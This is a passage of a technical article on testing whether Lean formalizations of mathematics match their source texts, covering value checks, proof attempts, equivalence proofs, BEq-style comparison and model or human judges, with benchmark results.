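∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
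```

At n = 0, one can reach only the identity. If d is at least 1, the right side is 0 and the first line fails. If d is 0, the right side is C for every n, because 0⁰ = 1 in Lean, so the group must be finite. The first line therefore accepts exactly the finite groups. It would pass a test with a finite group and a negative test with a group that grows exponentially. A test with the integers would reveal the error, because the first line wrongly rejects them. With 1 and −1 as generators, one can reach 2n + 1 integers in at most n steps, and 2n + 1 is at most 3n for every n > 0, so the corrected second line accepts them.

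### Attempted proofs as tests

Test lemmas check definitions one at a time. To find errors in whole statements, the project's maintainers regularly use automated provers such as AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove them. They do this for new submissions too, before adding them to the repository. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

When a definition returns no numbers, known special cases can serve as reference values. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one with 4k rows exists for every positive k. They know this for every k up to 166, but not for 167. If a prover disproved the formal statement for one of the known cases, the definition would have to be wrong.

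A quick solution to an open problem can also reveal a translation error. Erdős Problem 918 concerns coloring the vertices of an infinite graph so that neighbors have different colors. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colors, although its pieces with ℵ₁ vertices need far fewer. An internal draft required each of those pieces to need exactly ℵ₀ colors, and AlphaProof found a trivial solution.

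No such graph exists. If ℵ₀ colors are enough for a piece with ℵ₁ vertices, some color must appear on ℵ₁ of them. Those vertices have no edges between them, so they form another piece of the same size that needs only one color. The correction replaced "exactly ℵ₀" with "at most ℵ₀", the wording in a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal. A later paper had left out the "at most".

Proofs can also reveal unnecessary assumptions. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 at first included an unintended hypothesis. An AI system called Aristotle proved the statement without using that hypothesis, so the proof also held for the intended problem.

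Proof attempts are less effective at finding statements that are too weak. Such a statement is often true, so proving it looks like a success. Sosso and colleagues measured a similar effect in CLEVER, where writing a program and trying to prove it correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification, and this happened more often when the error had weakened the specification.

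The audit of *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful statements among 100, which gives some idea of what gets through review, test lemmas and proof attempts together. The random sample excluded open problems and contained 50 solved research problems, 34 tests, 9 API statements and 7 textbook results. The auditors combined corrections already made in the repository with manual checks and checks by language models, and they treat 14% as a lower bound. At most two of the 14 statements had a trivial shortcut, so looking for suspiciously easy proofs would have exposed few of them. AlphaProof attempted every statement in the sample ten times at each of two search budgets and did not disprove any of them, including the four that are impossible to prove as written.

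## Checks that go beyond sample values: equivalence proofs and reviewers

Besides checking a definition's values, one can prove that it agrees with a second formal definition on every input, or have a model or a person compare it with the original text. Either method can catch errors that a value check misses, but the second definition or the reviewer may be wrong too.

### What an equivalence proof adds

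An equivalence proof is a theorem of the form "for all n, f(n) = g(n)". The usual way to prove one is induction, which means proving the claim for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1.

The triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, ...) are a simple example. One definition adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and the other uses a formula:

```lean
def triangleSum : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => triangleSum n + (n + 1)

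def triangleFormula (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n * (n + 1) / 2
```

Here T(n) means `triangleSum n`. Lean rounds the division, so it is easier to start with the claim 2T(n) = n(n + 1), which contains no division.

- For n = 0, both sides are 0.
- Suppose that 2T(n) = n(n + 1). By definition, T(n + 1) = T(n) + (n + 1), so 2T(n + 1) = n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2). This is the claim for n + 1.

The claim therefore holds for every n. It also shows that n(n + 1) is always even, so dividing it by 2 loses nothing and the two definitions agree. Here is the same argument in Lean, where `ih` is the assumption about n:

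```lean
theorem two_mul_triangleSum (n : ℕ) :
    2 * triangleSum n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    have step : triangleSum (n + 1) = triangleSum n + (n + 1) := rfl
    rw [step]
    linarith

theorem triangle_eq (n : ℕ) : triangleSum n = triangleFormula n := by
  have h := two_mul_triangleSum n
  unfold triangleFormula
  omega
```

Once two definitions are proved equivalent, any result about either applies to both. This helps when the definition closest to the text is slow to evaluate or noncomputable. One can write a second definition that runs quickly, prove that the two agree, and run the value check on the fast one.

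Proofs by induction often need a stronger claim than the one of interest. Sequencelib's loop for the Fibonacci numbers keeps two numbers, x and y, which start at 0 and 1. Each round replaces x with y and y with x + y. The claim "after n rounds, x = F(n)" is true, but it isn't enough to prove the next case, because the next x is the current y and the claim doesn't include y. The stronger claim "x = F(n) and y = F(n + 1)" is enough, because one round later x is F(n + 1) and y is F(n) + F(n + 1) = F(n + 2). Much of the difficulty in automating these proofs is finding the right stronger claim.

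### Two definitions of the number of groups

Sequencelib's two definitions of A000001, the number of groups with n elements, look quite different. One counts the groups directly, using Mathlib's category of groups. The other counts the n-element subgroups of Sₙ, the group of all n! ways to rearrange n objects, and treats isomorphic subgroups as the same.

Moreira and Stubbs prove that these agree by using Cayley's theorem, which Mathlib already contains. The argument goes like this:

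1. Let G be a group with n elements, and let g be one of them. Multiplying every element of G by g rearranges the elements, so g gives a rearrangement of n objects.
2. Different choices of g give different rearrangements, because the one for g moves the identity element to g.
3. Applying the rearrangement for h and then the one for g has the same effect as multiplying by gh. The n rearrangements therefore form a subgroup of Sₙ that is isomorphic to G.

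Every group with n elements is thus isomorphic to one of the subgroups that the second definition counts, and each of those subgroups has n elements. So both definitions count the same types of group for every n.

Because the definitions are so different, a mistake in one would probably make the theorem false. Suppose the second definition counted all the subgroups without merging isomorphic ones. S₄ has seven subgroups with four elements but only two types, so the definitions would disagree at n = 4 and the theorem could not be proved. However, both definitions use Mathlib's definition of a group, so the proof cannot show whether that definition is correct.

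Sequencelib's software searches the library for theorems of this form and sorts the definitions of each sequence into classes whose members provably agree. Moreira and Stubbs plan to extend their automatic tactic to prove such theorems, which they expect to be useful when a new pipeline formalizes a sequence the library already contains.

### Why no algorithm decides equivalence

No algorithm can take any two computable definitions and decide whether they agree everywhere. To see why, let P be any program. Define f(n) to be 1 if P stops within n steps and 0 otherwise, and let g(n) always be 0. Both functions are computable, since we can find f(n) by running P for n steps. They agree on every input exactly when P never stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

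One can still search simultaneously for a proof that two definitions are equivalent and for an input where they differ. If every pair of definitions had one or the other, this search would always finish and would therefore decide equivalence, which no algorithm can do. So, if Lean's logic is consistent, some pairs of definitions agree on every input but cannot be proved equivalent in Lean.

A more common obstacle is that proving two definitions equivalent can require solving an open problem. Let f(n) be 1 if 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes and 0 otherwise, and let g(n) always be 1. Proving that f and g agree would prove the Goldbach conjecture. Equivalence is decidable for some restricted classes, such as the polynomials and linear recurrences for which checking finitely many values is enough.

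### Program pairs that need an inductive proof

In *A Mathematical Benchmark for Inductive Theorem Provers*, Gauthier, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned OEIS sequences into a large set of equivalence problems. Their search for programs that fit the listed terms ran for 209 rounds, up from 25 in the 2022 study, and found programs for 45,691 sequences. For each sequence, they recorded the shortest program and the fastest. After they removed identical programs and repeated problems, 32,124 pairs remained.

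They then compared the two programs in each pair on the first 100 inputs, as far as the time limit allowed. This removed 2,437 pairs, or about 8%, in which both programs had matched every listed term but disagreed later. The other 29,687 pairs form the benchmark. Nobody knows whether all of them are equivalent, and 5,435 were too slow or grew too fast for the full comparison.

Automatic tests picked out 16,197 pairs that probably require induction. The researchers tried three established provers, Vampire, CVC5 and Z3, with 60 seconds per problem. CVC5 did best and proved 504 of the 16,197.

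In *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2025) trained a small neural network to generate the stronger claims that proofs by induction need. The network generates claims for each pair, and Z3 has 200 milliseconds to find a proof using them. The software keeps the shortest set of claims that worked for each pair, trains the network on these sets, and repeats the process.

| Method | Proved, out of 16,197 | Share |
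|---|---|---|
| CVC5 in 2023 | 504 | 3% |
| Three provers, after simple additions to the problem files | 2,265 | 14% |
| Provers with induction claims chosen by hand | 5,079 | 31% |
| Learned induction claims | 5,565 | 34% |
| All methods together | 6,351 | 39% |

Most of the hand-chosen claims were of the kind that works for the Fibonacci loop. Z3 proved 1,806 problems with the claim "f(n) = g(n)" and 3,461 with "f(n) = g(n) and f(n + 1) = g(n + 1)".

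Some of the learned claims are less obvious. For A198766, one program computes v(0) = 1 and v(n + 1) = 5v(n) + 10, which gives 1, 15, 85, .... The other starts from w(n) = 7 · 5ⁿ. The problem is to prove that v(n) + 2 equals w(n)/2, rounded down. The network generated the claim v(n + 1) = v(n) + 2w(n), which can be proved by induction. It holds for n = 0, since 15 = 1 + 14. If it holds for n, then v(n + 2) − v(n + 1) = 5(v(n + 1) − v(n)) = 5 · 2w(n) = 2w(n + 1), so it also holds for n + 1. Setting the two formulas for v(n + 1) equal gives 5v(n) + 10 = v(n) + 2w(n), so w(n) = 2v(n) + 5. Half of this, rounded down, is v(n) + 2.

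This claim works for many pairs because it does not contain the numbers 5 and 10. It first appeared in one solution, and nine rounds later similar claims appeared in 31 solutions.

The results in the table are old, and neither study used a large language model. Gauthier and colleagues consider most of the problems "quite easy for a university student", so the systems that settled open OEIS conjectures in 2026 would probably solve far more than 39%.

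A proof that two of these programs agree does not show that either matches the OEIS description, because the search found both from the numbers alone. It would be more useful to prove that a fitted program equals a definition translated from the text, as Gauthier and Urban proposed in 2022. This would suit the definitions that Sequencelib took from that search. For the program that computes logarithms from Fibonacci numbers, the proof would fail, and a search for an input where the program and the definition differ would find 144.

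### Automated comparison with a reference

Statements need a slightly different method from functions. Many autoformalization benchmarks include a reference formalization of each statement, usually written by a person. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, developed a program called BEq to compare a model's statement P with the reference Q:

1. It gives Lean Q as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
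2. Lean's tactic `exact?` searches for a short proof of P from Q.
3. If this fails, a language model writes several short proofs, using only a fixed list of simple tactics.
4. The program swaps P and Q and repeats the steps.

BEq accepts a pair of formalizations if it can prove each from the other. For example, every finite group with an even number of elements has an element other than 1 that is its own inverse. One formalization of this theorem may express "even" as `Even (card G)` and another as `card G % 2 = 0`. A single line converts one condition into the other, and each formalization then follows from the other.

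BEq allows only short proofs made of simple steps, and each proof must use the other statement. Without these restrictions, any two true theorems would count as equivalent, because each can be proved from scratch without using the other. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" would be equivalent to "√2 is irrational". Equivalence proofs for functions don't need such restrictions, because the right condition is that f(n) = g(n) for all n, however long the proof is.

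To test BEq, Liu and colleagues had experts label 200 pairs of model translations and references from ProofNet. By their percentages, 70 pairs were equivalent and 130 were not:

| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Other pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's built-in test for equal expressions | 8 of 70 | 0 of 130 |
| Majority vote of 16 answers from DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60 of 70 | 25 of 130 |
| BEq | 51 of 70 | 0 of 130 |

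BEq agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the pairs, and all of its mistakes were failures to accept an equivalent pair.

*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) replaces the language model with a fixed series of Lean tactics. This version, BEq+, needs no graphics processor and is easier to reproduce. It first tries `exact?`. If that fails, it tries to match the conclusions of the two theorems and prove that the assumptions of one follow from those of the other. On 3,752 labeled translations, 98.0% of those that BEq+ accepted were faithful, but it accepted only 48.3% of the faithful ones.

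Failure to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a translation is wrong. If "no proof found" meant "not equivalent", more than half of the faithful translations in that test would count as wrong. Showing that two functions differ requires an input where their values differ, and showing that two statements differ requires a proof that they aren't equivalent. Otherwise the result is "unknown". BEq+ is still useful for comparing systems, because its misses affect all of them. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, its scores correlated at 0.97 with human-judged accuracy.

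### When the reference is missing or wrong

Someone translating a new definition usually has no reference to compare it with. Existing references can also be wrong. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean 4 references (31.8%) and released a corrected version. When the reference is wrong, BEq rejects faithful translations and accepts those that repeat the mistake.

One possible substitute is to have two models translate the same text and then try to prove the results equivalent. If the translations differ at some input, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous, and that input shows where to look. Even if they are equivalent, both may contain the same misreading. For example, one model might write the misread totient from earlier as a count, and the other as the formula n − d(n) + 1, where d(n) is the number of divisors of n. The two look different but provably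 agree for every positive n, and both give the wrong value at 6.

Mohammad and Sheikh use another method that needs no reference. A language model derives facts from the text, some that should follow from the statement and some that should not. It translates these into Lean, and automated tactics test whether each one follows from the candidate. On their benchmark of 2,183 pairs, this method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful statements, and type checking caught 41.2%. But the facts come from a model's reading of the text, so a misreading can affect both the candidate and its tests.

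### Judging and back-translation

The most direct check is to compare the formalization with the text, using a model judge to assess whether they have the same meaning. This requires no reference values, second definition or proof, and it can detect a missing condition even when the formalization matches every known value.

In back-translation, one model translates the Lean code into ordinary language without seeing the original text. A model or a person then compares the two texts, which doesn't require knowing Lean. The version of `numDivisors` that stops at n − 1 would become something like "the number of whole numbers below n that divide n", and the difference from "the number of divisors of n" is easy to see.

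The translation back can hide the error, though. A model may translate `numDivisors` as "the number of divisors of n" based on the name alone. Replacing the names of new definitions with neutral ones before translating should help. Lean's arithmetic is harder to deal with. A model may translate `n - 1` as "n − 1", which looks right even though Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0. Asking the model to spell out every such subtraction and division would make these cases visible.

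### How often judges agree with people

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested judges on 227 university-level statements without reference formalizations, taken from four open textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded every compiled translation from 0 to 10. The researchers accepted a translation if both grades were at least 9.

Three people then reviewed translations by Aristotle, an AI system for formal mathematics, without knowing the judges' grades. The combined test of compiling and judging agreed with the majority of reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 accepted translations. Of the 13 rejected translations, six had failed to compile, and the reviewers agreed with four of the seven rejections made by the judges. The judges' acceptances were thus much more reliable than their rejections, although seven rejections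 is a very small sample.

The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with any two agreeing on between 76% and 91% of the cases. In one case, the text required a map between groups to be an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same place. The translated theorem stated only that the map is injective, because the map's type in Lean already made it a homomorphism. One reviewer accepted the translation and two rejected it.

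Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested, Gemini also accepted 1,309, so using both judges ruled out only 17 more translations than using GPT-5.2 alone. The researchers note that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

A judge can also become outdated. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of each model's translations. A closer review of 54 rejected translations that compiled found translation errors in only four. Opus 5.5 took part in that review and so partly judged its own work. But Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two differently, so the grades were at least inconsistent.

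This happens partly because fewer errors are left to find. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 400 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 360 of those and 60 faithful ones, so most rejections are justified. If only 20 are unfaithful, it rejects 18 of those and 98 faithful ones.

False rejections do more harm in a repair loop, because the model revises a formalization that was already correct. Xu and colleagues prove that the share of problems where a correct first draft ends up wrong is at most the share where the checks rejected a correct first draft. They also prove that, for a fixed series of candidates, adding a check that never rejects correct work cannot increase the share of problems where a wrong formalization passes. So a failed search for an equivalence proof should not trigger a revision by itself, nor should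 a judge's low grade unless it comes with a specific reason.

### Reviewing definitions inside large projects

In a large project, the meaning of a theorem can depend on definitions spread over many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) collects 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, including those on Fermat's Last Theorem and the prime number theorem. Each case contains a mathematical claim or definition, its formalization, and the project definitions it depends on, with all proofs removed. Half of the cases include at most about ten declarations from the project, but two include more than 4,700.

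The researchers found likely errors by reading the projects' histories. In one statistics project, a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS" corrected a theorem about a series of random quantities, each of which should have an average of 0 given everything known before it. The old version also required each quantity to be already known at that point. A quantity that is already known and has an average of 0 must be 0, so the theorem covered only the trivial case. The mistake was in how the definitions combined and could not be seen from the theorem's name.

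According to the reference labels, 87 formalizations are faithful and 110 are not. The most common problems are wrong or missing conditions (48 cases), followed by wrong formulas or quantities (30).

Six models judged all the cases, once with a one-line instruction and once with a long prompt that required a step-by-step comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol with the short instruction had the best accuracy, 0.827. Answering "unfaithful" every time would have scored 0.558. The published rates correspond to these counts for GPT-6.1 Sol, leaving out a few unusable answers:

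| Prompt | Unfaithful cases caught | Faithful cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 89 of 110 | 12 of 86 | 0.827 |
| Step-by-step | 101 of 109 | 39 of 85 | 0.746 |

With the short prompt, the best judge missed about one unfaithful formalization in five. The long prompt caught more of them but flagged almost half of the faithful ones. It may still be better if a person reviews everything the model flags.

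GPT-6 Astra proposed each label, and a person decided the case only if Astra was unsure or its answer conflicted with the project's history, for example by calling the version before a repair faithful. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both come from OpenAI, and if they share some misjudgments, 0.827 is too high.

A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. One text requires a finite integral domain, a number system in which every element has a negative. The formalization also allows systems without negatives, so it is not faithful. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it for an unrelated reason, and its explanation included the false claim that the formal conditions guarantee negatives. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, are a counterexample. They meet the formal conditions, but 1 "or" anything is 1, so nothing can be added to 1 to give 0. GPT-6 Astra reviewed Sol's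 101 correct rejections with the long prompt and classed the reasons in 92 of them as consistent with the reference explanation.

Scattered definitions are also a problem for human reviewers, and software can reduce how much they have to read. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, the tool Lean Atlas displays 227 connected declarations. Its companion, Lean Compass, selects the 14 whose meaning a reader needs to check.

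### Which errors each method catches

How well a method works depends on the kind of error. For example, Qiu and colleagues describe a formalization released by OpenAI that omits the manuscript's condition that a certain geometric object be two-dimensional. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission. No table of values exists for such a theorem, and an equivalence proof would need a second formalization that includes the condition. A careful reader can find the omission by comparing the formalization with the manuscript. But a reader can easily overlook a formula that is wrong only at n = 0, while a value check that includes 0 will always catch it.

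| Method | Errors it can catch | What it needs | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value check | Wrong values at the tested inputs | Reference values, and a definition that Lean can run or reason about | The reference values and all untested inputs |
| Equivalence proof, including BEq and BEq+ | Any difference from another formalization | That formalization, and a proof short enough to find | The other formalization |
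| Model judge | Missing conditions, wrong concepts, altered claims | The text and every definition the code depends on | The model's reading of both |
| Back-translation | Differences that are visible in ordinary language | A model that has not seen the text, and someone to compare | The translation back, especially for Lean's arithmetic |
| Human review | The same as a model judge, plus conventions the text leaves unstated | An expert in the subject and in Lean, with enough time | The expert's attention and judgment |

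The methods can also be combined. If a judge rejects a definition, the software can ask the judge for an input on which the text and the code should give different values. Lean can then compute the code's value, and the OEIS or a hand calculation can provide the correct one. If the judge cannot name such an input, the objection may still be right, but a person should review it before a model changes the code.
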